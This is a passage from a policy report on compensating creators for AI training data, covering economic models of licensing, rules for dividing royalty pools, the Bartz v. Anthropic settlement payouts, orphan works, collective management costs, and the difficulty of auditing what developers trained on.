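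- Huang, Fu and Ghose found that users contributed less to a platform after it introduced generative AI, while contributions rose on a competitor that had banned it.
- Goldberg and Lam found that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a stock-image site began to accept AI-generated ones.

Different sites and methods gave similar results, so the effect is probably real, but the studies don't all measure the same thing. The site Goldberg and Lam studied let AI images compete with human ones, so the photographers may have left because of the competition and not because anyone trained AI on their work. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that some creators moved to another site. If they did, the total loss of pictures was smaller than the first site's loss.

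None of the studies shows why creators cut back. Most photographers on Unsplash give their pictures away, so lost income is an unlikely explanation there. They may have objected to AI developers using their work at all, in which case a royalty might not bring them back. A study of stock images also reveals little about novelists or reporters, who face different competition from AI and earn their living in other ways.

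Other evidence suggests that money does matter for creative work, at least when it rewards new works. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 extended copyright on existing works, which raised prices but led to little or no new work. This supports Peukert's focus on the flow of new works. He suggests that a statutory license could cover only future works. India's plan would charge for training on both old and new works.

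### Which missing works would matter?

A fall in output harms AI only if models would have learned something from the missing works that they can't learn elsewhere. Measuring the flow of new works with a single number obscures this, because a lost holiday photograph then counts as much as a lost repair manual.

Payment matters most to producers who barely break even. University researchers, government statistics offices and Wikipedia's volunteers would publish without license fees. A large newspaper can support itself with subscriptions and advertising. But a small site that reviews hiking boots depends on visitors for its income. If chatbots answer its readers' questions, the owner may close the site or put it behind a paywall, and either way models lose a source on a subject that few others cover.

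A charge does the most good where the work is useful to models, would disappear without payment, and is too small to license privately. A levy that pays every work equally would spend most of its money on people who would have published anyway. Such a levy also would not help where contributors never wanted money. Activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell markedly after ChatGPT's release, probably because people could ask a chatbot instead of posting questions.

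### Why might individual rights pay too little?

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, are more pessimistic about individual licensing than its usual critics, who object to the cost of negotiating. In their model, creators earn too little to do their best work even though negotiation is free.

Each creator offers an imperfect answer to the same question. A better work comes closer to the truth, and the model calls this quality precision, k. Precision costs the creator (c/2)k², so each improvement is more expensive than the last. A single AI company pays a price p for each unit of precision and combines all the works it buys. With N equally good creators, the precision of the combined answer is:

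K = Nk / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how similar the creators' errors are. When ρ is 0, every work adds new information. As ρ approaches 1, the information in the works overlaps more, and a hundred works are worth little more than one.

In the ideal outcome, creators would improve their work until the next improvement cost as much as it added to the combined answer. In the market they stop exactly halfway. The company can get better work only by raising the price, and it then has to pay the higher price for all the quality it was already getting. It therefore buys less quality than would be worthwhile for everyone together. With 11 creators and c = 1, the results are:

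| Correlation between works | Price per unit of quality | Quality in the market | Ideal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The price of a work falls as works become more alike. A journalist who sells an AI company her report on an election also sells much of what the company could have learned from her rivals' reports, so it has less reason to pay for theirs. Each seller unintentionally lowers the price the others can get, and no single seller can prevent this by refusing to sell.

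Farboodi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to both this similarity and the company's market power. But their algebra suggests that market power alone is the cause, because quality is half the ideal even when the works have nothing in common. Similarity lowers the price and the ideal quality by the same proportion, since there is less reason to want eleven careful versions of one report. If market power is the cause, stronger competition among AI companies for creators' work could help even if the works stayed alike.

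In a second version of the model, creators follow a common fashion or prejudice to different degrees. The most original creators put in about half of their ideal effort, while the most conventional put in roughly 79% or more. Original creators lose more because their ideal effort is much higher, not because the company pays a lower rate for their work.

The proposed remedy is an intermediary like ASCAP that would bargain for all creators together. It would charge developers a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each additional work, so they would have little reason to train on less. It would also take a small share of the revenue from widely used works to pay a bonus for original ones. This part is a sketch, and the three researchers have not yet run the simulation meant to test it. They also acknowledge that someone would have to judge how original each work is, which is harder than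 counting uses.

The model exaggerates how much creators depend on AI companies, because its creators have no other customers. In the model, creators would therefore produce nothing if developers could train for free. But on the image sites with measured declines, uploads fell by about a fifth. The researchers plan to let creators sell directly to the public in a later version.

### Can payment cost creators their customers?

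*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which creators do have other customers. The market is a site like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, where a customer can buy a photographer's picture or generate one with the site's own AI. The site trains its AI on the photographers' pictures and sets the price of both.

Suppose two photographers, one better than the other, sell through the site and each receive 30% of the income from their pictures. If the site doesn't pay for training, the weaker photographer stays only as long as her income from sales covers her costs. If she leaves, her pictures leave the training data, and the AI becomes worse and harder to steer toward what customers want. The site therefore prices human pictures low enough that she still makes some sales.

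Now suppose the law requires the site to share 30% of its AI income equally among photographers who allow training. The weaker photographer can cover her costs from that share without selling a single picture. The site no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human pictures and more customers turn to the AI. With one set of values that Luo and colleagues use as an illustration, their formulas give these results:

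| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who choose the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Customers who choose the better photographer | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who choose the weaker photographer | 5% | 0% |
| Price of a human picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker photographer's income before costs | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Better photographer's income before costs | 0.037 | 0.090 |
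| Site's profit | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Both photographers earn more, the weaker one almost fifteen times as much, but all of her income now comes from supplying training data. Her customers switch to the AI, although it is no better and no cheaper than before. Customers lose nearly all of their surplus, because human pictures cost more and the site charges AI users the full amount the pictures are worth to them. The total benefit still rises by about 5%, since the AI fits customers' wishes more closely. The site loses money from the change, so in this example it would not pay for training unless the law required it to. If photographers' costs were high enough, the site would choose to pay, because keeping them through sales would cost it more.

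The result doesn't depend much on how the site divides the money. If it pays by each photographer's contribution to the AI's quality, the better photographer gets a larger share, but the weaker one still loses all her sales. The result depends more on how good the AI is. When customers have to work hard on their prompts, some go back to human pictures. The result also depends on photographers being able to take their pictures out of training when they leave. A site with permanent rights to the pictures would have less reason to protect sales.

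This mechanism works only if a company both trains on creators' work and controls their sales. OpenAI does not sell novels, so paying novelists would not let it raise the price of their books. Google is a closer match because it controls much of the traffic publishers depend on. If Google paid publishers enough for AI uses that they kept their sites open to its crawler, it would have less reason to keep sending them readers.

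The result depends on how the money reaches creators. In this model, the weaker photographer receives her share only if she stays on the site. If a levy instead went into a common fund that paid her whether she stayed or left, the site would again have to protect her sales to keep her pictures.

### Why do the models disagree?

Economists' calculations conflict most over individual licensing. In Peukert's licensing market, creators take most of AI companies' income, while in Farboodi and colleagues' model they get too little to do good work. The results differ because Peukert gives rightsholders as a group half of the bargaining power, whereas Farboodi and colleagues have each creator face a single buyer who sets the price. The deals so far look more like Farboodi and colleagues' model, since their known value is a small fraction of $32.2 billion a year.

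Joint bargaining would move creators from the second situation toward the first and correct the weakness that Farboodi and colleagues describe. But a CMO able to withhold everyone's work could also push prices up to the level that makes Peukert's licensing market so costly for users. Safeguards like those on ASCAP would limit that risk, but a judge would then settle the fee, making the result close to a statutory license.

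The models also differ on what users would pay. A royalty raises the price of AI in Peukert's model, but in Luo and colleagues' model the price of human work rises and the price of AI stays the same. Farboodi and colleagues leave out users' prices. Only Peukert estimates how much new work a royalty would produce, and that estimate is based on Unsplash. Luo and colleagues hold the quality of creators' work fixed and don't settle whether payment for training would sustain new production once the sales are gone.

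## Who ends up with the money?

Economists' models mostly treat creators as one group or a few similar sellers. In practice, someone has to divide the money among millions of works, and the rule for dividing it can matter more to a writer than the rate developers pay.

### One pool, three rules

In an invented example, developers pay $100 million into a pool for a year's use of a corpus, or collection, of 9 million works totaling 90 billion words. The body that runs the pool spends 10% on its own costs, leaving $90 million. During the year, chatbots fetch works from the corpus 3 billion times.

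The table compares three ways to share out the $90 million. One of the works is a 120,000-word novel that no chatbot fetches, and the novelist's contract gives her publisher half of any such income. Another is an 800-word blog post that chatbots fetch 10,000 times.

| Rule | Rate | Novel | Novelist's half | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per work | $10 per work | $10 | $5 | $10 |
| Pay per word | $0.001 per word | $120 | $60 | $0.80 |
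| Pay per retrieval | $0.03 per fetch | $0 | $0 | $300 |

Equal pay per work favors people who publish many short pieces. A website with 100,000 posts of this length would earn $1 million, compared with $80,000 if the pool paid by the word. Equal pay also gives owners a reason to split their works, since a novelist who published 40 chapters separately would earn $400 instead of $10. Pay per word gives them a reason to pad, which takes little effort now that a chatbot can write the extra words. Pay per retrieval favors works on topics people are currently asking about, so a novel that helped teach a model to write good dialogue but is never retrieved earns nothing.

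The payments also depend on who registers with the pool. If the owners of only 3 million works registered and the rules divided all the money among them, equal pay would rise from $10 to $30 per work. Part of each payment would then come from the shares of works whose owners never heard of the scheme.

### Individual deals

Under an individual license, the money goes to whoever signs the contract, usually a publisher, a platform or a picture agency. Whether the people who made the works get any of it depends on their own contracts with the seller. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) searched 73 publicly disclosed data deals for terms that share revenue with creators and found them in six. Only one of the six had a public figure, $2,500. Another 15 deals had public prices, totaling $677.3 million, so documented payments to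 creators came to less than $4 for every million dollars.

That ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance. The other five revenue-sharing deals may have paid creators much more, but their amounts are not public. Newspapers also pay their reporters salaries. A staff reporter usually doesn't own the copyright in her articles, but she may benefit if an AI license keeps the paper in business. The owner doesn't have to spend the money on journalism, however, and a freelancer's share depends on her contract, which she may have signed long before anyone thought of AI training.

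The structure of the deals is better documented than the amounts. Jia and colleagues counted only three deals with recurring payments. They argue that one-off payments, poor records and weak bargaining power reinforce one another. An earlier audit of more than 1,800 datasets found that over 70% omitted license information. Without a record of who made what, nobody can send a royalty to the right person, so sellers take a lump sum. Once paid, they have little reason to keep better records.

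Platforms that host their users' writing have passed on the least license money to the writers. Reddit gave the volunteers who wrote its posts none of its $203 million in license fees, according to Jia and colleagues. Sharing the money would have given each volunteer little. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, and if 100 million people had contributed posts (a round number for illustration), an equal split would give each of them 60 cents a year.

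Stock-image companies share some of their AI income. Shutterstock pays photographers through a contributor fund, and Adobe pays a bonus to those whose pictures it used to train its image generator, Firefly. Individual payments are small because there are so many pictures. If a company licensed 500 million pictures for $100 million and passed on 30%, the share in Luo and colleagues' model, each picture would earn 6 cents. A photographer with 2,000 pictures would receive $120, and an agency with 200,000 would receive $12,000, even if most of its pictures were near-copies of each other.

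Jia and colleagues would instead pay contributors according to how useful their data is. They propose a marketplace that tests datasets on small models, estimates how much each one improves the result and divides the price accordingly. One method they suggest is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each contributor receives the average improvement from adding its data, calculated over every possible order of adding the contributors. If a model needs one report on an election and ten newspapers offer nearly identical ones, each newspaper gets a tenth of the value. If only one newspaper covered a local flood, it gets the full value of that report.

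This would correct the stock-photo problem, because near-copies would earn little. But it would also push payments for ordinary work toward zero, a "race to the bottom" that the researchers acknowledge they have not solved. Their marketplace is a design that has not been piloted.

### Collective management organizations

A CMO shares out money under its own rules, so the company that signed the deal doesn't decide how much a songwriter gets. ASCAP, for example, pays half of each royalty to a song's writers and half to its publishers, and sends the writers their half directly. Authors get a smaller share where more groups have a claim. They received about 35% of what private copying levies raised in 2018, because performers and producers also have rights in a recording or film.

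Income among authors is much more uneven. The cultural economist Ruth Towse found that most artists receive little from copyright. CMOs generally pay according to use, and audiences concentrate on a few works, so a CMO can follow fair rules and still pay most of its members very little.

The formula for dividing the money can increase or reduce the concentration, and people have argued about this longest in music streaming. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month and the service keeps nothing. One plays 90 songs by a pop star, and the other plays 10 songs by a folk singer. Most services pool the money and divide it by total plays, so the star gets $18 and the folk singer $2. If each subscriber's money went only to the artists she played, both artists would get $10. Peukert notes that researchers who have compared the two formulas disagree about which is fairer.

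How a collective management organization (CMO) divides license fees would matter even more with AI companies. A software agent working for a bank might fetch 5,000 pages in an afternoon, while a student asks five questions that each require one page. If the CMO pooled the money and divided it in proportion to fetches, the agent's reading would count a thousand times as much as the student's. Publishers of financial data would gain at the expense of those who write for students.

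STIM's equal split of training money avoids this problem, but it favors songwriters with large catalogs. At the earlier example's €5 a song, a writer with 400 songs would receive €2,000 and one with five songs €25.

Automation can reduce the cost of handling many small claims. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with a database of works and lets the rightsholder block a match or take the advertising income. By 2021 it had processed hundreds of millions of claims, more than 90% of which ended in payment rather than blocking. Peukert considers such systems a close substitute for collective licensing but mentions concerns that they favor large rightsholders. A record label can employ people to register its catalog and contest mistakes, but a musician who works alone might do neither.

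### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* lawsuit, the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement case, is the best evidence on paying many rightsholders directly. The settlement's administrator had to find the owners of nearly half a million books, decide how to divide the money and pay them.

The settlement compensates rightsholders for books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen in 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2022. It is not a license. Anthropic says neither collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. Rightsholders gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept the right to sue over what its models produce and over anything it did from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

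**Which books qualified.** According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide by the main American writers' organization, a book had to meet these conditions:

- Anthropic downloaded it from one of the two libraries.
- It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
- Someone registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
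- That registration took place before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

The last condition matters because American law allows statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of loss, only for works registered in time. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million books, and 482,460 works, or about 7%, made the final list.

**What each book earned.** Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The novelist Courtney Milan worked out the payment per book from the judge's figures, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), on a blog that warns writers about bad publishing deals, published her calculation:

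| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6 million |
| Reserve for administration and other costs | $18.2 million |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 in total |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377.5 million |
| Works claimed | 440,490 |
| Payment per work | $3,127 |

The payment is the same for every book, whether it is a bestseller or a monograph that sold 300 copies. It is about four times the $750 minimum for statutory damages and far below the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. The judge rejected objections that it was too low, because a trial could have left authors with nothing.

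Fees and costs took about 8% of the fund, close to the 10% in the invented example. The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund and then for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Martínez-Olguín calculated that the second request was almost seven times the value of the lawyers' hours at normal rates, and she awarded 3.75 times that value instead. The reduction added about $195 to the payment for each book.

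The administrator expects to spend around $15 million, or $34 for each claimed work. That is about 1% of a $3,127 payment but more than three times the $10 each work earned in the hypothetical pool.

Rightsholders claimed 91.3% of the eligible works, compared with around 10% in a typical class action. The administrator had used contact details from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organizations and Amazon, and sent notices covering 99.5% of the works on the list. The sum at stake and the publishers' involvement probably helped too. A levy that owed each author $5 might not draw as high a share of claims.

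The unclaimed money goes to the works that were claimed, not back to Anthropic. If owners had claimed every work on the list, the payment would have been about $2,855 per work. Nobody claimed 41,970 of the works, which raised the payment for each of the other works by about $272.

In the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement, the default split for a trade or university press book is half to the author and half to the publisher, or about $1,564 each. Lawyers for the authors and publishers based this split on common contract terms for money won in copyright suits, and they made it optional because nobody could review every contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). Self-published authors can claim the full amount, and authors who regained their rights before August 10, 2022 generally can too.

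Textbooks and professional books have no default split, because their contracts vary more. Authors have reported that the publishers Wiley and Pearson claimed between 75% and 90% of the payment. If the publisher took 90%, a textbook's author would keep about $313.

Equal pay per book also favors whoever owns the most books. The publisher Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the list, about 3% of the total, and Writer Beware estimated Bloomsbury's share at $21 million. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work widely read, expected in *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025) that many of the books would be scholarly works and textbooks from the largest academic publishers. Many authors resent the split, since they wrote the books and the publishers have already profited from selling them. Publishers can reply that piracy infringes their exclusive license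 to publish.

When authors checked their claims in September 2026, many found that publishers had claimed too much. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), some publishers claimed the entire payment for books still in print, and others claimed a share of books whose rights they had returned. One author found 16 such books. Most of this looks like error rather than greed. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about a bulk claim form, and HarperCollins corrected its claims within days.

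The administrator extended the time for resolving disagreements from 30 to 60 days. Even an honest mistake could delay an author's money, because the first round of payments covered only undisputed works. A company offered to buy authors' claims for up to $1,500 a book, payable at once.

The first payments, of $2,203.56 per work, went out in the week of November 23, 2026. The remaining 30% or so depends on Anthropic's last deposit. Anthropic owes it within 30 days of going public, and it listed its shares on November 19, so the deadline is around December 19 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). Authors will have waited more than five years since the first download, and some think the money is small compensation for the continuing threat from AI (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*).

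### Who is left out?

An author could miss out on payment simply because her publisher had not registered her book. One novelist complained that her first publisher had cost her about $4,500 by failing to register three of her books, and would still collect half the money for the two it did register. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors for books it failed to register, and the Authors Guild (2026) has asked other publishers to do the same and to give up their claims on books long out of print.

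People with unregistered books kept their right to sue Anthropic, but without statutory damages they would have to prove what they lost, which is very hard for a single book. They also had no say in the settlement. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the judge declined to hear.

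Other writers are left out because they never owned the copyright. Companies often commission books as work for hire, which makes the company the legal author. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, owns about 400 of the listed books this way and could have kept roughly $1.2 million. It is passing the money on to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026). It chose to do so, and writers whose former employers keep the money have no claim to it.

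Foreign rightsholders had a harder time because most countries protect a book without registration, so their publishers have little reason to register in Washington. The judge refused a request from eight Italian publishers to widen the settlement. Language was also a barrier, as the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website is in English and French. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who speaks Spanish, heard about the settlement from a friend on February 10, 2026, one day after the deadline for opting out. Martínez-Olguín allowed her to opt out late, and Esquivel is among about 100 authors and publishers who have sued separately.

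CMOs can do better for foreigners because they have agreements to collect for one another's members. A novelist in Kenya could be paid for use in Sweden if a Kenyan CMO represented her and had an agreement with a Swedish one. But many countries have no CMO for some kinds of work. A fund that supports only European culture would give her nothing, however often developers used her books.

People who write forum posts usually own the copyright in them, but the terms they accepted let the platform license the posts to others. They are also the most expensive people to pay, because many use pseudonyms, no CMO represents them, and a few hundred words would earn less than a bank transfer costs. Yet their answers to questions about broken dishwashers or tax forms may be worth more to a chatbot's users than many of the books on the settlement list.

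Money from a charge based on copyright cannot reach people whose data copyright does not protect. Medical records, for example, consist mostly of facts, which nobody owns. In 2017 the British data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had not adequately informed patients that it would share their records with DeepMind, Google's AI company. A copyright levy would give those patients nothing, although developers might value their records more than any novel. It would also give nothing to people whose clicks and ratings teach a system which answers users prefer.

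### Flat payments and cultural funds

Two remedies would make the distribution less dependent on catalogs and contracts.

A flat payment gives every eligible person the same amount. If 300,000 authors registered with the invented pool, each would receive $300, whether they had written one book or fifty. This is easy to calculate, and most authors would receive more than they would if paid per word, since a novelist would need to hold all the rights to 300,000 words to earn as much that way. If only human beings could claim, a flat payment would also remove large publishers' advantage.

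The flat payment doesn't depend on how much a work is used. Authors whose books developers rely on most would subsidize people who published one short story, and the most successful authors might prefer to leave and license their works on their own. The rules would also have to define who counts as an author. If one blog post were enough, hundreds of millions of people could apply and each would receive less than 50 cents. Requiring a published book would again exclude forum writers. A fixed sum would also attract fraud, because anyone could qualify by having a chatbot write a book.

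Some scholars would extend the idea to everybody through a data dividend, in which companies would share their profits with the public because everyone's data helps to produce them. This would include the patients and forum writers whom copyright leaves out, but each person would receive very little. The invented pool would pay the EU's roughly 450 million residents 20 cents each.

A cultural fund pays for new work rather than existing work. Senftleben would send his levy to the social and cultural funds of CMOs, and Mistral has proposed a central European fund. With $90 million, a fund could make 4,500 grants of $20,000, each enough to let someone spend months writing a book. The same money spread equally over the corpus would pay $10 per work, which is unlikely to prompt anyone to write. If the aim is to keep new works coming, as in Peukert's model, a fund is a better use of the money.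 It can also support people without a publisher or CMO, since anyone can apply.

A grant fund would pay nothing to most of the people whose works developers used. A committee would also have to choose the winners, and committees tend to favor established artists who know how to write an application. The government or CMO that appoints the committee would gain influence over what gets made. That could trouble reporters especially, since a newspaper that depends on grants has to consider who awards them. An author who objects to AI training would also see her work used to finance somebody else's.

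A pool can combine the two kinds of payment by setting a minimum. Suppose the invented pool paid by the word but sent no payment below $50. Owners of works longer than 50,000 words would be paid, and the shares of all shorter works would go into a fund for grants. The pool would avoid millions of transfers that cost more to make than they are worth. But it would also give grant winners money that poets, bloggers and reporters had earned, which would be fair to those writers only if the fund reserved a similar share for short work.

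## Can these schemes be run at the scale of AI training?

Dividing license money requires finding the owners, establishing which works a developer used and making payments worth more than they cost to send. American copyright lawyers disagree about whether this is possible for the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model.

### Would professional works be enough?

Matthew Stratton, a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, which has about 110 members, argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025) that a developer needs contracts with only two industries, publishing and news. One license from a large publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, while Books3, a pirated collection that large developers reportedly trained on, held only about 190,000. Fifteen news groups, including Gannett and News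 Corp, account for 10% to 13% of the web addresses in OpenAI's WebText and two public imitations of it.

Stratton adds that developers can afford the fees and that no single refusal to license would hurt them. To support the second claim, he quotes Meta, which told the US Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable".

*The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) starts from the volume and variety of text that a leading model needs. *The New York Times* would take about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and the text would still be too uniform. The table extends this comparison to books, assuming 130,000 tokens each.

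| Text | Tokens | Compared with Llama 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| One year of *The New York Times* | 47 million | 0.0003% |
| The 190,000 books in Books3 | 25 billion | 0.2% |
| The seven million pirated books that Anthropic downloaded | 910 billion | 6% |
| The 130 million books that Google counted worldwide in 2010 | 17 trillion | 113% |

Books alone would match the volume only if developers could license nearly every book ever published, and most of those books are not controlled by any publisher still in business. By Stratton's news figures, fifteen contracts would leave almost nine tenths of the addresses unlicensed. The datasets probably overstate the share of news, because they contain pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for.

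The quality of text matters as well as the volume, since developers value edited prose more than an equal amount of forum chatter. In June 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released Comma, a small model trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as a Llama 2 model of the same size from 2023. So a developer can build a useful model without training on the open web, but Comma falls far short of the leading models Sag has in mind.

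The two arguments conflict mainly over the law. Stratton sets aside blog posts, reviews and social media threads as a separate problem, but copyright protects a blog post as fully as a novel. If training always required permission, developers would need it for both, and Sag's objection would be decisive. American fair use law could treat them differently, because judges consider the harm to a work's market. A court could find that unlicensed training harms publishers who sell licenses but not someone who posted a product complaint. Developers would then need licenses from roughly Stratton's 110 publishers and fifteen news groups.

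Meta's remark about substitutable data also weakens Stratton's case on price, because a publisher can't charge much if developers can do without it.

In *Generative AI*, a lecture at a copyright conference, Samuelson (2025) said that authors and publishers may both claim the training rights, because many signed their contracts before AI was a concern. Outside music, the United States has few organizations that could collect and distribute the money. The Copyright Clearance Center and others offer licenses, but Samuelson thinks it unlikely that they hold the rights to license works at the scale developers need. They also lack the data, which is why developers sign with publishers. She expects transaction costs to "swamp payouts".

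Samuelson developed the argument in a 2026 PNAS article on the feasibility of collective licensing, which also considers statutory payments and levies on commercial AI. According to *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), she finds that large publishers may negotiate successfully, but that the costs facing individual authors make collective licensing infeasible without some intervention. Legislation could provide that intervention, though in her lecture she doubted that Congress would pass any.

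She also points to two failed precedents. Under a proposed settlement over its scanning of library books, Google would have paid $60 a book and given 63% of its revenue from selling access to a registry for rightsholders, but the court rejected the deal. The Copyright Office then proposed a collective license for digitized books, and most of the responses were negative. Neither scheme went into operation, so they are better evidence about the politics of such schemes than about how hard they are to administer.

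Malone and Pasquale, who support a "learnright", reply in Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* that useful payment schemes have emerged for many new technologies. Sag explains why the best-known example, ASCAP, may not carry over to AI. ASCAP sends no check for less than $100 and no direct deposit for less than $1. It can set these minimums because it has data on which songs stations play, so the people who get nothing are those whose songs were hardly played. An equivalent body for language models would have no such data, so it would have to split its money equally among everyone who ever wrote a book, a song or a social media post. Few shares would reach the minimum, and Sag concludes that the body would operate more like a tax. That is a serious objection to a CMO that promises to pay individuals, but not to a levy for cultural grants, which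 is openly a tax.

### Finding the owners

Orphan works are copyrighted works whose owners nobody can identify or find. A 2010 study for the European Commission conservatively estimated that Europe had three million orphan books, about 13% of its books in copyright. Searching for owners is slow even when it succeeds. In a British Library trial published in 2011, staff spent an average of four hours per book looking for the rightsholders. At that rate, the searches for seven million books would take 28 million hours, or a year's work for about 14,000 people.

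The owners of books are relatively easy to identify because books have title pages and library catalog entries. A photograph on the web may have passed through ten sites that removed the photographer's name. Meta told the Copyright Office that developers would have to identify "millions and millions of rightsholders" to pay them tiny royalties. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, disputes this in *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential* and sees it as an admission that developers used the works first and worried about owners later. That complaint may be fair, but the owners are still hard to find.

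*Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) proposes attaching the information to each work instead. A camera or editing program would write a signed record of where the work came from into the file, and the creator would add machine-readable license terms. Because many platforms strip such records, a registry would keep a copy that anyone could look up with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture.

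The fingerprint in the current international standard is 64 bits long. Balan and colleagues calculate a 50% chance that two different pictures share a code once the registry holds five billion, but one shared code among that many would misdirect only one payment. More seriously, they argue that the method is too crude to tell apart pictures with small differences, which could produce many false matches. Newer fingerprints based on neural networks work better but are hard to standardize. None of these fingerprints labels the billions of pictures that developers have already copied.

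A scheme can avoid searching for rightsholders by paying only people who register, as India's CRCAT would. Authors then have to register themselves, and many will not. Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that a voluntary collective license covers only rightsholders who know about it and choose to join, and that smaller creators often lack the time or administrative capacity to do so.

### Matching the money and paying for the office

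Royalties can fail to reach copyright owners even after they are collected. In 2018 Congress created the Mechanical Licensing Collective to collect songwriters' royalties from streaming services such as Spotify. A service knows which recording it played, but it may not know who wrote the song or how several writers split the royalties. When the collective began work in 2021, the services handed over about $424 million in past royalties that they had not matched to anyone. The law eventually lets the collective divide unclaimed money among known copyright owners by market share, so royalties owed to a songwriter with missing paperwork can go to a large publisher.

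Streaming services had logged every play, and the works were all of one kind, with an established industry behind them. An AI scheme for text would start with worse records. How much money it failed to match to owners would depend on its rules. Equal payments for registered works require only a list of owners, while payments based on use also require a reliable record of use.

Established music societies have modest running costs. ASCAP and Britain's PRS for Music each spend roughly 10% of what they collect on administration, and GEMA about 15%. Streaming services pay the Mechanical Licensing Collective's running costs separately, so the collective does not deduct them from royalties.

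These percentages depend on the size of the average payment. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expects to spend about $34 for each claimed work. To keep that cost between 10% and 15% of collections, a scheme would have to bring in $227 to $340 per work. A German CMO with a few million songs and a steady income from radio can collect that much, but a registry for forum posts cannot. The cost would fall after the first year, since the registry would already have the owners' bank details, but it would not fall to zero because authors move, die and sell their rights.

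Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Essential Economics of Collective Copyright Management in the Twenty-First Century* (2025) argues that a collective management organization should be compared with its real alternatives, such as direct licensing or a commercial agency, because a perfectly efficient market doesn't exist. By that standard, a 15% overhead may be low. Two companies that negotiate a contract pay lawyers on both sides, but nobody publishes those fees as a share of the price. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026), written for the Copyright Clearance Center, gives the example of employees who use articles from many publishers and countries in their daily work, including in prompts to AI systems. Few companies could clear each use separately. The example is persuasive for companies' internal use, where the customers are easy to identify and already pay for journals.

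### Checking what a developer trained on

A developer that pays for each work, or gets a discount for works it has already licensed, has a reason to understate what it used. The EU's mandatory summaries of training data list only web domains, so they cannot show whether a particular article was included.

The data for a fuller inspection would be easy to store. At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Developers object because they regard their choice of data as a trade secret, and a complete list would also help plaintiffs. The Anthropic settlement shows that inspection can work for books. Lawyers compared the downloaded files with publishing and copyright records to draw up the list of eligible works. They could do this because a lawsuit had forced Anthropic to disclose the files and most books have an ISBN.

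An auditor would find it much harder to prove that a list is complete. A developer could register a fingerprint of its dataset before training, which would stop it from altering the files later but would not reveal a second dataset. Repeating the training run would show whether the list was complete, but it would cost as much as the original run. Testing the finished model is unreliable for detecting a text that appeared only once in its training data. A developer can also train on text that another model wrote, so its dataset could contain no novels even if the other model was trained on thousands.

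These difficulties explain why GESAC wants courts to presume use when a developer is not transparent. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also emphasize records. They argue that legal liability depends on how a developer obtained and copied its data, so filtering a model's answers afterward cannot undo an unlawful copy. They want developers to build in verifiable compliance before training starts. A developer that did this for legal reasons would already have most of what a royalty scheme needs. Courts still disagree about the paper's premise that unauthorized training is infringement.

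A levy on revenue needs none of these checks, only the developer's accounts.

### Can anyone measure a work's influence on a model?

A per-use royalty for training requires data attribution, which estimates how much one work contributed to a particular output. Suppose a chatbot writes a passage about a shipwreck, and a novelist believes it learned from her book. In principle, the calculation has three steps:

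1. Record the probability that the model assigns to the passage.
2. Remove the novel from the training data and train the model again from scratch.
3. Record the probability that the new model assigns to the same passage. The difference is the novel's contribution.

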